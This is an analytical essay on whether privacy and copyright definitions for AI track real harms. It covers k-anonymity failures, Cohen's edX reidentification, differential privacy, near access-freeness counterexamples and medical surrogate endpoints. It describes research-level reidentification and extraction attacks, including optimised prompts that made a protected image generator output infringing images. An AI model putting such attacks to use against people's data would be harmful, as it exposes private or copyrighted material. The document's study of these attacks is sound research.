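Buyers and regulators can check a certificate more easily than the absence of a harm, so companies have a reason to want whatever researchers can certify. There is little direct evidence of how much this demand affects research. NIST wrote its guidelines on differential privacy partly to help buyers judge vendors' claims, which suggests vendors find such claims useful. The history of unlearning is evidence against a strong effect. Privacy law prompted much of the research, but researchers chose retrain equivalence themselves, and European courts have also accepted suppression.

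Rogaway argues that differential privacy suits powerful institutions. In the usual setting, the owner of the database is trustworthy and the people who query it are the adversary, but he thinks the owner is often the main threat. He worries that companies can use the definition to make large-scale data collection look harmless. When he put this to Ilya Mironov, an expert on differential privacy, Mironov replied that a company can treat its own analysts as the adversary, and that in some versions people keep their data to themselves. Rogaway accepted both points but expected companies to choose centralised designs anyway, because they want to hold the data.

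Rogaway makes a similar argument about fully homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it. In 2014 an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, suggested this encryption could let the government collect everyone's data in encrypted form and search it under a court's supervision. Rogaway calls this nonsense, partly because it is unclear who would hold which keys. He thinks funding such research gives surveillance agencies political cover.

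His best evidence about funding is a hand count of papers at the CRYPTO conference that acknowledged outside US funding. Fewer than 15% of them named the Department of Defense between 2000 and 2010, compared with 65% between 2012 and 2015. The count shows who paid, but not whether the money changed what people studied. Two researchers had remarked in 1993 on how little attention Chaum's problem received, so the later rise in military funding cannot have caused that neglect.

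### A count of 1,322 privacy papers

The largest study of where research effort has gone is the review by Mireshghallah and Li. They collected papers from 2016 to 2025 at eight leading conferences: three on security, three on machine learning and two on language processing. They then used the language model GPT-4.1 to pick out 1,322 papers on privacy in modern AI and assign each to one of their five types of exposure. To check the assignments, they compared the model's labels with a person's on 50 papers, and 96% matched. The paper counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

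| Type of exposure | Research topics counted | Share | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model repeats training data | Membership inference, extraction, model theft, DP training, unlearning | 48.4% | 640 |
| Chats leak from the provider | Federated learning, computing on encrypted data, secure hardware, running models on the user's device | 43.6% | 576 |
| Model infers personal attributes | Locating photographs, profiling users | 5.8% | 77 |
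| Model passes on private material it is handling | Hidden instructions in documents, contextual integrity | 2.0% | 26 |
| Model gathers scattered public facts | Extracting personal information from public data | 0.2% | 3 |

The first two types make up 92% of the papers, but they concern different problems. Researchers working on the first try to limit or detect what a model retains from its training data. Those working on the second mostly try to keep raw data away from a central company. Federated learning, for instance, trains a model across many devices without collecting their data in one place.

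The smallest shares are uncertain, because a 4% labelling error rate would put about 53 papers in the wrong row, more than the last two rows contain. Errors of that size would hardly affect the contrast between the top two rows and the rest. The contrast is sharpest at the machine-learning conferences, where 4.4% of papers concern the last three types, compared with 13.4% at the security conferences and 20% at the language conferences.

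Mireshghallah and Li attribute the pattern to the large communities that have formed around particular technologies, such as differential privacy and federated learning. This fits the idea that researchers prefer problems that are ready to work on, but we can't tell from a count of papers why researchers wrote them.

### Do the counts show misplaced effort?

Mireshghallah and Li call the 48.4% a "significant misallocation" of research effort. They argue that models seldom repeat text from their original training unless it appeared several times, so this risk is overrated. But they consider memorisation during fine-tuning a real and understudied risk. Papers on both risks fall in the same row, so the figure does not show how much effort went into the one they think is overrated.

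Effort is misallocated if moving some of it elsewhere would prevent more harm. Whether it would depends on how serious each harm is and how much another paper could reduce it, and a count of papers measures neither. Mireshghallah and Li write that technical approaches currently "offer little traction" against the most pressing harms. For example, some providers could train on a whole conversation if the user clicked thumbs-up, even if that user had opted out of training. The obvious remedy is to change the policy, so a shortage of machine-learning papers about it would not be a failure of research.

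Some of the neglected harms have partial technical remedies. Mireshghallah and Li describe small models that help people reword their posts to reveal less about themselves, and a system of cooperating models that leaked 18% to 19% less private information. More research on these remedies might well be worthwhile.

The review may also have missed relevant work. It left out conferences on how people use computers and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium, which Rogaway describes as home to researchers who care about surveillance and the people it affects. If researchers who start from a social need tend to publish outside the main venues, as Rogaway's comparison suggests, the review's count will understate their work. The ten-year window is also a problem, because language models have only recently made inference and search cheap. Before 2024, papers on attribute inference mostly studied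 what an attacker could learn from a model's internal representation of a text.

The second row of the table is better evidence of drift than the first. Federated learning and encrypted computation could prevent providers from seeing users' chats, but they sometimes reduce performance or convenience too much to be practical. Mireshghallah and Li expect companies to keep collecting chats centrally. If so, much of this research improves protections that most chatbot users will not receive. But under the review's rules, this row would also include a paper on training a model across several hospitals without pooling their scans, and a hospital might well use that method.

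### When proofs become cheap

If researchers keep using old definitions partly because proving theorems earns them credit, that incentive may change now that AI systems can prove theorems too. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

One prediction is that people will put more effort into choosing definitions. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, points out that once the proof checker Lean has verified a long argument, a person needs to check only whether the formal statement, including its definitions and assumptions, matches what they meant. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, but its proof runs to hundreds of pages. Miranda also warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. This is a good account of where human judgement would be most useful, but it offers no evidence that researchers are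 putting more effort into choosing definitions.

Bessis fears that making proofs easier to produce will instead lead to many results that add little understanding. His example is Math Inc, a start-up that used AI to translate Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning proofs about packing spheres into about 200,000 lines of Lean. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, had spent years on the same project. They wanted general definitions that later work could reuse, but the AI's version provided none that people could follow. According to Bessis, the company had taken the credit for being first, so nobody had much reason to do the remaining work. One expert advised young people to choose projects that AI companies were less likely to disrupt.

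Bessis also cites the mathematician Daniel Litt on First Proof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026. By Litt's count, AI systems solved between six and eight of them. He noticed that human authors often invented useful new objects and terms while writing their solutions, whereas the models usually did not. The mathematician Peter Scholze has argued that people find good definitions by working on problems they cannot solve without a new concept. If a machine solves the problem without a new concept, nobody has to look for one.

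These are early cases from pure mathematics, and neither Bessis nor Miranda counts how many new definitions researchers propose. For now there is more evidence for Bessis's prediction, since he can point to a project that produced the proof while work on definitions stalled. The equivalent in safety research would be that certified radii keep getting larger and privacy bounds keep getting tighter, while the norm balls and units of privacy stay the same.

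But faster proofs could also make it easier to replace a definition. Someone who proposes a new privacy definition has to show that some useful algorithm can satisfy it, and that its guarantees combine sensibly over repeated use. This can take months, and may reveal that the definition is useless. An AI system that attempted these proofs quickly would let researchers discard bad definitions sooner and try more of them. They would still need a reason to do this, and Bessis thinks that will require mathematicians to change how they judge one another's work.

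## Can a definition be repaired once it is shown to miss the harm?

Researchers usually replace a definition after someone finds a counterexample, a system that satisfies the definition but still allows the harm. This has happened several times in work on publishing data about people and on copyright in generative models. Some replacements dealt only with the latest counterexample, while others removed the assumption that had allowed it.

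### Hiding in a group of k

A hospital that publishes patient records for research can delete the names, but a few ordinary facts often identify a person anyway. Aloni Cohen (2022) notes in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses* that 44% of people in the 2010 US census were unique by census block, age and sex alone. In 1998 Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney proposed *k-anonymity* as a remedy. The publisher picks out the *quasi-identifiers*, the columns an attacker might know from elsewhere, and makes their values less precise until every row matches at least k − 1 others in those columns. The table below is 3-anonymous if the quasi-identifiers are postcode and age. Each star hides a digit.

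| Postcode | Age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| 9101* | 30–39 | Hepatitis |
| 9101* | 30–39 | Hepatitis |
| 9101* | 30–39 | Hepatitis |
| 2003* | 50–59 | Asthma |
| 2003* | 50–59 | Hepatitis |
| 2003* | 50–59 | Diabetes |

Suppose Ana's neighbour knows that she is 34, lives in postcode 91012 and went to this hospital. Three rows could be hers, but all three list hepatitis, so the neighbour learns her diagnosis without finding out which row is hers. A larger k would not help if everyone in the group had the same disease.

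Ashwin Machanavajjhala and colleagues responded in 2006 with *l-diversity*. In its simplest form, every group must contain at least l different diagnoses. Ana's group fails this test and the second group passes it with l = 3. But a group whose three diagnoses are gastritis, a stomach ulcer and stomach cancer also passes, even though it reveals that everyone in the group has a stomach disease. A group can also pass when a diagnosis is far more common in it than in the whole table. If 1% of the people in a table have HIV, and five of the ten people in one group have it, that group contains two different values and passes with l = 2. Yet an attacker who places someone in the group can raise their estimate that the person has HIV from 1% to 50%.

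In 2007 Ninghui Li and colleagues proposed *t-closeness*, which requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to be within a distance t of the mix in the whole table. For a yes-or-no fact such as HIV status, the distance is the difference between the two proportions. In this example it is 0.49, so a publisher who had set t at 0.1 would have to regroup the rows. The distance can also treat related diseases as close together, which addresses the stomach disease example. But a small t removes much of what a researcher would want to learn, and at t = 0 every age group and postcode has the same mix of diagnoses.

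### What the blurring gives away

All three definitions rely on the publisher to guess correctly which columns an attacker might know. Cohen tested this on records that Harvard and MIT had published from their online edX courses. Experts had made the data 5-anonymous to comply with a US law on student privacy. They checked 17 combinations of columns separately. One was the list of courses a student took, and each of the others covered a student's gender, birth year, country and activity in a single course.

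When Cohen combined all these columns, 33,925 of the 476,532 students (7.1%) were unique. Even the list of courses alone did not meet the standard, because the experts had deleted some rows after checking it, which left 245 students with a list nobody else shared. Many records lacked a gender or birth year, which made some matches ambiguous, but 9,125 students were unique even allowing for that. Cohen then paid $119.95 for a month's subscription to a LinkedIn recruiting service, looked for 135 of the students, and, with an estimated confidence of 90–95%, identified three, all of whom had failed to complete a course.

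Cohen found that these definitions can fail even if the publisher treats every column as a quasi-identifier, as a defender might say it should have. In that case l-diversity and t-closeness add nothing, since no sensitive columns are left to protect, and all three definitions reduce to k-anonymity. This can still fail because the choice of what to hide carries information. Suppose a program makes a table 2-anonymous and hides no more than it has to. The table has two old people, one rich and one not, and the program publishes two identical rows reading "old, wealth hidden". If both had been rich, or neither, their rows would already have matched and the program would not have needed to hide their wealth. An attacker can therefore conclude that exactly one of them is rich, and restore both original rows.

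Cohen proved that for certain kinds of data, every method that blurs values in fixed steps and hides no more than necessary is open to such an attack. In one construction, which uses contrived data, the attacker recovers every value in every row with probability as close to 1 as desired. A weaker attack works on more natural data. Cohen did not test the attacks on real anonymisation software, and knew of no free package guaranteed to hide as little as possible. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence that k-anonymity depends on an unstated assumption about the data than that most published tables are open to this attack.

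Differential privacy (DP) avoids the problem because it constrains the algorithm instead of the finished table, so it also limits what the algorithm's choices reveal. In Ana's case, the hospital could publish noisy counts. At ε = 0.1, the standard noise for a count has an average size of 10, so a published count near 3 would tell her neighbour very little.

Dwork and colleagues published differential privacy (DP) in 2006, a year before t-closeness, so DP was not the last of these attempted repairs. The edX team chose k-anonymity several years later. According to Cohen, one attraction of k-anonymity is that each published row still corresponds to a real person's record, which data users like and DP does not offer.

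### Singling out one person

European law gave researchers a different reason to look for a definition. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, and it mentions "singling out" as one way to identify a person but does not define it. The Article 29 Working Party, an official advisory body, had concluded that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not". Cohen and Nissim (2019) set out to check this mathematically in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out*.

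Their starting point was that an attacker singles someone out by giving a description that fits exactly one person in the data. But no method of publishing data can prevent this, because an attacker who sees nothing at all can often do it. In a dataset of 365 random people, the description "born on 15 March" fits exactly one of them with probability

365 × (1/365) × (364/365)^364 ≈ 37%.

Allowing attackers a success rate of 37% would not work either, because a method that published somebody's full record 20% of the time would then count as secure. Cohen and Nissim therefore made the baseline success rate depend on how rare the attacker's description is. If a description fits a fraction w of the population, it fits exactly one of n random people with probability n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1). For a description that fits one person in a million, such as "a vegan concert pianist who speaks Dutch and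 was born on 15 March", this probability is about 0.04% among 365 people. A method is secure if its output does not let an attacker single people out with very rare descriptions noticeably more often than this baseline.

DP meets this definition and k-anonymity does not, which is the reverse of the Working Party's conclusion. A detailed 5-anonymous table may describe a group of five people so precisely that almost nobody else in the population fits. An attacker can then add an unrelated condition that a fifth of people satisfy, such as a birthday in the first 73 days of the year. This picks out exactly one of the five with probability 5 × (1/5) × (4/5)^4, or 41%, while so few people fit the combined description that the baseline is close to zero.

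Cohen and Nissim accept that lawyers could read the regulation differently. Someone could even argue that singling out means whatever k-anonymity prevents, but Cohen and Nissim warn against defining privacy by what a particular technique happens to provide.

They also say their definition is necessary for anonymity but not sufficient. Failing it is strong evidence against a method, but passing it proves much less because the definition covers only random samples and attackers with no other knowledge of the data. Two methods that each pass can also fail when used together. For example, one could publish a secret key computed from part of the data, and the other a person's record encrypted with that key.

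### Close to a model that never saw the work

In US copyright law, someone who claims infringement must show that the defendant had access to the work and produced something substantially similar. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition around these two elements. For each copyrighted work C, choose a "safe" model that was trained without access to C. A model p is *k-near access-free* if, for every C, every prompt x and every output y,

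p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_C(y | x).

If the safe model would produce something like a certain poem with probability 2^−100, and k is 20, then p produces it with probability at most 2^−80.

This definition looks like DP, but it restricts only what the model outputs. A model could satisfy it with the whole training set stored in its weights, provided the outputs never showed it. Vyas and colleagues argue that this suits copyright, because leaking a few bits about a patient's diagnosis can seriously violate privacy, whereas copying a few bits of a novel is not enough to infringe.

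Their basic method needs no added noise. A developer splits the training data in two, with each copyrighted work in only one half, and trains a model on each half. For every possible output, the developer takes the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. If only one model has memorised a poem, the other gives it a tiny probability, so the poem's probability normally stays tiny after rescaling.

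### Is copyright a kind of privacy?

Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* that definitions of this type forbid both too much and too little. Copyright protects an author's expression but leaves the ideas and facts free for others to use. It also permits some copying of expression. The US Supreme Court, for example, sided with the rap group 2 Live Crew, who had borrowed heavily from Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody. A model whose output must resemble that of a model never trained on the song will rarely produce such a parody.

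Training the safe model for Orbison's song on the song itself, but letting it learn only the permitted uses, does not fix this, because p must also stay close to the safe models for all the other works. If those models were not trained on the song, they give the parody a very low probability, and p must do the same.

The definitions forbid too little because a model can learn protected expression from works other than the original. CommonCanvas learned Mickey Mouse's appearance from personal photographs, and a model trained on Andy Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince could reproduce what was original in the Lynn Goldsmith photograph he based them on.

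### A model that meets the definition and copies

These objections concern how well the definition fits the law. Aloni Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, showed that near access-freeness can also fail at the narrower task of preventing word-for-word copying.

His first counterexample uses the method of splitting the data in two. Suppose the training program stores each book under a short description of its ideas that contains none of the author's protected expression, and the model recites the book when a prompt matches the description. Only one of the two models has stored a given book. Given a matching prompt, that model recites the book with probability 1, and the other model gives the book a probability of, for example, one in a trillion. The combined model takes the smaller of the two probabilities for each output, which is one in a trillion for the book and zero for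 everything else. After rescaling, it recites the book every time.

The theorem of Vyas and colleagues still holds here because k can vary with the prompt. For this prompt, k is about 40, and 2^40 times a trillionth is about 1, so the theorem allows any probability.

Fixing k for all prompts does not solve the problem. Suppose k = 1 and the safe model answers every prompt with a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. A second model answers prompt number i with the i-th bit of its training data. It gives the correct bit with probability 1, which is exactly 2^1 times the safe model's probability of one half, so it satisfies the definition. But a user who sends enough prompts can read out the entire training set.

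These models would have to be built deliberately, and Cohen thinks near access-freeness may still be useful in many natural settings. But Li, Shen and Kawaguchi found some evidence of a practical weakness when they attacked an image generator protected by a version of the method. With a picture's original caption as the prompt, they got an infringing image 0.40% of the time with one attempt and 13.64% with repeated attempts. Optimised prompts raised these figures to 8.52% and 77.36%. Their version differed from the published algorithm, so the experiment does not settle how well the original would do.

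### The clean room

Before proposing a replacement, Cohen set a test that near access-freeness fails, which is that any worthwhile definition should exclude what he calls *tainted* training methods. A method is tainted if some fixed way of prompting can make the model copy works from any training set, using only the ideas in those works. Someone who prompts the model this way cannot be to blame for the copying, because they know nothing of the author's expression.

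Cohen's replacement borrows the idea of a clean room, where a company that wants to make a compatible product without copying gives its engineers a specification but keeps the original product away from them. In the clean room for a copyrighted work c, the user works with a model trained on the same data minus c and everything derived from c. A user is *β-blameless* if, in every such clean room, the chance of producing something substantially similar to c, or to any other work missing from the data, is at most β. A training method is *(κ, β)-clean* if every β-blameless user has a probability of at most κ of copying any copyrighted work when using the real model. The definition applies to the user's final output, after any number of prompts, and under a mild assumption it excludes tainted methods.

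Cohen proves that DP training is clean if the dataset is *golden*, which means that at most one item in it derives from any one copyrighted work. It may contain the cover of the Beatles' *Abbey Road* or a parody of the cover, but not both. This condition answers the Warhol objection, and it is needed because DP protects single records, so its guarantee weakens with each extra copy. If the data give access to N copyrighted works, the theorem holds for

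κ ≥ (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

The factor N makes this hard to achieve. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and a negligible δ, someone writing a wedding toast who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about 3 × 10^−9. A famous novelist who accepts a one-in-a-billion risk needs about 3 × 10^−17. Cohen's own figures, 10^−6 for the toast and 10^−15 for the novel, are larger than his formula allows. He conjectures that a careful person can achieve a β between 10^−6 and 10^−9, which is just about low enough for the toast but far too high for the novel. He expects a finer analysis to reduce the factor N, because most works are nothing like what a given user is writing.

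Cohen calls it hopeless to build a golden dataset big enough to train a large model from scratch. A dataset of tens of thousands of items seems feasible and might be enough to fine-tune an existing model. But if that model has memorised a novel, an innocent user may reproduce the novel even in the clean room. That user is then not β-blameless, and the guarantee does not apply. Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits that he has no good argument that people can avoid copying works they know, beyond the observation that they seem to manage it every day.

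He accepts that no formal definition, including this one, captures all of copyright law, so he prefers one that is too strict, since it can still be sufficient to prevent copying. The theory also suggests a simple rule that the provider should pay if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts can determine by inspecting the data.

### Claiming less

Another response to a counterexample is to keep the definition narrow and say so. A good example is the harm of *reconstruction*, in which an attacker rebuilds records from a model or a set of statistics. *Data Reconstruction* (Edith Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) traces a series of attempts to define it.

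An early definition compared the attacker's success rate with that of the best blind guess. Suppose half the pictures in a collection are copies of the *Mona Lisa* and the rest are photographs of private citizens. Blindly guessing the *Mona Lisa* almost always works, so the permitted success rate is close to 100%, and an attacker can recover a citizen's photograph without violating the definition. The next version counted only items whose chance of appearing in a fresh collection fell below a threshold. This excludes the *Mona Lisa*, but no single threshold suits every kind of data. If the data are random bits and the attacker tries to recover one of them, any guess would be right for half of all fresh datasets. With a threshold below one half, no recovery counts, so every algorithm satisfies the definition, including one that publishes all the data.

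The 2024 replacement, *Narcissus resiliency*, uses the attacker's own performance as the baseline. The attacker produces a reconstruction from the algorithm's output on the real dataset, and a referee compares it with that dataset and with a fresh one from the same source. A reconstruction of the *Mona Lisa* matches both equally well, while one of a citizen's photograph matches only the real dataset. An algorithm is secure if no attacker matches the real dataset much more often than the fresh one.

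*Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on what the attacker knows. Under its definition, *Bayesian extraction safety*, the attacker knows how likely each possible source of the data is, but not which one the data came from. In the motivating example, an algorithm takes a table of random bits and publishes whether each pair of neighbouring bits in a row is the same or different. Anyone who already has a person's row can check it against the published results, so membership inference is easy. But each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, and nobody can reconstruct a row.

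Kaplan and colleagues state that their definition is not a privacy definition, because an attacker may still learn sensitive facts. If two neighbouring bits recorded how someone voted in two elections, the output would reveal whether that person had switched sides. The definition also excludes attackers who start with a list of candidate rows, because they could check each row against the output.

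The narrower claim allows some useful algorithms. Other researchers had proved that certain learning problems cannot be solved accurately without exposing many training records to membership inference. Kaplan and colleagues show that, under the same conditions, an algorithm can solve such problems and still prevent reconstruction. This could help a developer who worries about leaking credit-card numbers but not about revealing who was in the data.

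### What the better repairs have in common

The repairs that lasted did more than rule out the latest counterexample. Machanavajjhala's group and Li's each added a condition on the finished table, and the next attack worked on tables that met it. Differential privacy dropped the idea that one can judge privacy from the table, which addressed a whole family of attacks. Cohen's clean-room definition similarly replaced a limit on single answers with a limit on everything a user might do with the model.

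It also helps to compare what an attacker can do with and without the data, since this separates real leaks from lucky guesses. Near access-freeness includes such a comparison but still fails, because it compares only one answer at a time. A definition also has to hold when many prompts or several releases are combined. DP still holds, though its guarantee weakens at a known rate, whereas k-anonymity and Cohen and Nissim's definition do not.

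Even a good repair can move the difficulty elsewhere. Under DP, the developer must choose the unit of privacy, and the clean-room theorem assumes golden data and blameless users. This is still progress if somebody can check the new condition. Experts can count how often a novel appears in a training set, but no one can measure a user's β.

### Whether repair has to end

Edith Cohen and colleagues doubt that a single correct definition of reconstruction exists, since every attempt so far has either included cases that do not seem like reconstruction or left out cases that do. Che and colleagues describe a similar "zoo" of definitions of memorisation in language models. In copyright, what a definition needs to capture can change, because courts decide case by case what counts as fair use. Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather have computer scientists help judges apply a vague standard, by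 measuring things like originality, than look for a formula to replace it.

An endless series of repairs would matter less if people stopped using one definition to identify both safe and unsafe systems. Edith Cohen and colleagues propose using two. The first is strict enough that any system meeting it is safe from reconstruction, and the second describes attacks so clear that any system vulnerable to them is unsafe. Researchers can then improve each definition separately and leave the cases in between undecided.

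Data release already works roughly this way for singling out. DP is sufficient to prevent it, and Cohen and Nissim's test is enough to reject k-anonymity, although neither captures everything people mean by privacy. One exact count of a hospital's hepatitis patients falls between the two standards, because it does not satisfy DP but does not on its own help anyone single out a patient. If the hospital publishes enough such counts, an attacker can combine them to single out patients.

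## How can researchers detect that a definition has drifted from the harm?

Most repairs to privacy and copyright definitions began when somebody happened to find a counterexample. Medicine has more systematic methods for detecting when a measure fails to track the harm. Doctors have long used surrogate measures for outcomes that take years to observe, and patients have died because doctors trusted a bad surrogate.

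### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and those with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppress these beats. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming report in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that doctors came to prescribe them to hundreds of thousands of patients a year, although nobody had shown that the drugs saved lives.

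Researchers in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) first gave each patient encainide, flecainide or moricizine and recorded their heartbeat. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), a drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. So the surrogate, extra beats, had already improved in everyone who took a drug in the main trial.

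In April 1989 the researchers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients on them were dying. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991), a fuller account of the two drugs, reports the deaths below.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia (abnormal heart rhythm) | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
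| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

After an average of ten months, patients on the drugs were 2.4 times as likely to have died, and the researchers did not know why. They kept testing moricizine until August 1991, when excess deaths led them to stop that part early too, according to Veeva's registry record, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*.

Doctors could not easily have noticed this in their own practice, because patients whose extra beats are easy to suppress have a lower risk of fatal arrhythmia even without treatment. A doctor who compared them with patients whose beats resisted treatment would have seen the first group survive more often and might well have credited the drugs.

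### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition of a valid surrogate. If researchers can validly test whether a treatment affects the true outcome by testing whether it affects the surrogate, the surrogate is valid. Let Z be the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, set out three criteria, which in simplified form are:

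1. The surrogate predicts the outcome: Pr[T | S] ≠ Pr[T].
2. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome: Pr[T | S, Z] = Pr[T | S].
3. The treatment's effect on the surrogate changes the average risk of the outcome.

The second criterion is the hardest to meet. In CAST, it would mean that patients with the same number of extra beats had the same risk of dying, whether they took the drug or a placebo. If so, and if fewer extra beats meant a lower risk, the drugs should have reduced deaths. They increased deaths, so they must have affected survival in some way that the number of extra beats did not reflect.

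A correlation between surrogate and outcome satisfies only the first criterion. *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make* (2003) shows with a diagram that a treatment can improve the surrogate and worsen the outcome, even when the two are perfectly correlated within each group. For example, suppose an untreated patient's risk of death, in percent, is half their number of extra heartbeats per hour, while a treated patient's risk is twice that number. If a drug cuts the average from 10 extra beats to 4, the average risk of death rises from 5% to 8%.

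A surrogate that works for one treatment can fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and reduce heart attacks and similar events. Combined hormone therapy after menopause also lowers cholesterol, but a large trial found that it increased such events.

MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) point out in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* that a study can use Prentice's criteria to reject a bad surrogate but never to confirm a good one, because the second criterion requires proof that a difference is exactly zero. Statisticians therefore often pool many trials and ask whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. DeMets and colleagues describe such an analysis of 24 trials of a type of cancer immunotherapy. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but across the trials, the correlation between a treatment's effect on shrinkage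 and its effect on survival was only 0.57. Blood pressure has worked better as a surrogate in testing drugs that lower it.

MacCormick and colleagues also recommend three questions from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, which carry over well to safety definitions:

- *Could the treatment do harm by another route?* DP training makes a model less accurate, so a doctor who relies on it may get a wrong answer.
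- *Could something else explain why the surrogate and the outcome go together?* Companies that train with DP may leak less because they are also more careful about who can open their files.
- *Could the treatment improve the surrogate for one group of people while the harm falls on another?* Record-level DP best protects people who appear in one record, but those most at risk may appear in a hundred.

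### Measuring something nobody can observe

Safety researchers seldom have a measure of harm as clear as a count of deaths. Psychologists have a similar problem with intelligence and personality, which they cannot observe directly. They ask whether a test has *construct validity*, meaning that it measures what they intend it to measure. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this idea to computer systems, treating validity as a matter of degree and recommending several kinds of evidence.

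For example, US health providers use software to choose patients for extra care. It predicts each patient's future costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. Only 18% of the patients that one such model selected were Black, which is surprising given how much worse the health of Black Americans is on average. Researchers then compared the predictions with a separate measure of health, and found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with similar predicted costs. Black patients often had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them.

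Developers of AI benchmarks often skip such checks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity. Of the benchmarks that defined what they measured, nearly half used a contested definition, such as that of "harmlessness".

These ideas suggest six tests for a safety definition. A hypothetical hospital will serve as the example for all six. It fine-tunes a language model on 200,000 clinical notes to make a chatbot for patients and staff. It uses DP training with ε = 2, and the unit of privacy is one note. The chatbot can also open a patient's file to answer questions about appointments and test results. The hospital wants to prevent anyone outside a patient's care team from learning the patient's diagnosis.

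### Build a system that meets the definition and still does harm

Suppose a program counts the notes that mention HIV for each patient on a fixed list, adds random noise to each count, and prints the names of patients whose noisy count is above 15. Each note belongs to one patient, so adding or removing a note changes only one count, by at most 1. At ε = 2, the standard noise for such a count has an average size of 0.5. With this noise, the program satisfies the hospital's definition with δ = 0.

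A patient with 30 notes that mention HIV will almost certainly appear on the printed list. The program would miss her only if the noise lowered her count by 15 or more, which has a probability of about one in 20 trillion.

This counterexample proves that note-level DP is not sufficient to keep diagnoses secret. It does not show that the hospital's chatbot reveals diagnoses, because nobody would train a chatbot this way. The models Cohen designed to copy books while remaining near access-free have the same limitation. To find out whether the weakness matters in practice, the hospital could add invented patients with one, ten or thirty notes to the training data and try to extract their diagnoses. Failing to find a counterexample is some evidence for a definition, but its strength depends on how thorough the search was.

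### Build a system that breaks the definition harmlessly

Now suppose the chatbot outputs the exact number of notes in its training data. Removing one note always changes the output from 200,000 to 199,999, so the chatbot violates DP at every ε, for any sensible δ. But nobody learns a diagnosis from this number, so preventing this harm does not require DP, and a failed DP audit does not by itself prove that patients are in danger.

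Auditors often use membership inference attacks to measure privacy. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) reviewed representative attacks and concluded that they pose only a weak threat under realistic conditions. Developers who rely on these attacks may therefore overestimate the risk and choose defences that make a model unnecessarily less useful.

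Whether a violation is harmless depends on the setting. If someone discovers that a general hospital's chatbot was trained on a man's notes, they learn only that he was a patient there. If the notes come from an HIV clinic, the discovery probably reveals his diagnosis.

A definition can still be a good safeguard when violating it causes no harm, but a harmless violation suggests that differential privacy may be reducing accuracy partly to provide protection that patients do not need.

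### Look for a cheaper attack

Gilmer and colleagues suggest that the formal game may be missing something important about the system's security if an attacker can get what they want more easily without making the classifier err, for example by knocking over a stop sign.

A patient's neighbour could try to extract her diagnosis from the memory of the hospital's model, which might take thousands of attempts and still fail. He could also give the chatbot her name and date of birth and ask it to open her file. If that works, lowering ε from 2 to 1 will not stop him, so the hospital should first fix how it checks identities.

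DP can still be useful when attackers have an easier route to patient data. Once the hospital has fixed its identity checks, the model's memory may become the easiest route left, so the hospital needs to repeat this test after every major change. The result also depends on the attacker. A thief who copies the model's weights but not the patient files would have to extract patient data from the model, so the DP guarantee matters a great deal against him.

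### Change something that should not matter

A good measure should give similar scores to equally harmful situations. Jacobs and Wallach describe a failure to do this in Universal Credit, a British benefits system that added up people's wages over a month starting on the day they applied. Someone who received two monthly paychecks in that period seemed to earn twice as much as they did, and could lose money they needed. The developers might have caught the problem by moving the start date and checking whether the result changed.

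The form of a test can also affect its results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. One analysis covered benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests. Benchmarks that scored answers the same way tended to rank the models similarly, and this effect was about twice as strong as the effect of measuring the same concept. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal resembled other multiple-choice tests more than it resembled refusal tests with written answers. Thaker and colleagues found the same kind of sensitivity when they made harmless changes to the wording of unlearning benchmarks.

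Suppose the hospital installs new software that saves each consultation as three notes instead of one. The patients and their secrets stay the same, but the privacy bound for a whole consultation weakens from ε = 2 to ε = 6, so the largest change it allows in any probability rises from a factor of 7.4 to 403. If the hospital keeps reporting ε per note, its published figure will still be 2. The protection that this figure represents therefore depends on how the software divides text, which doesn't matter to patients.

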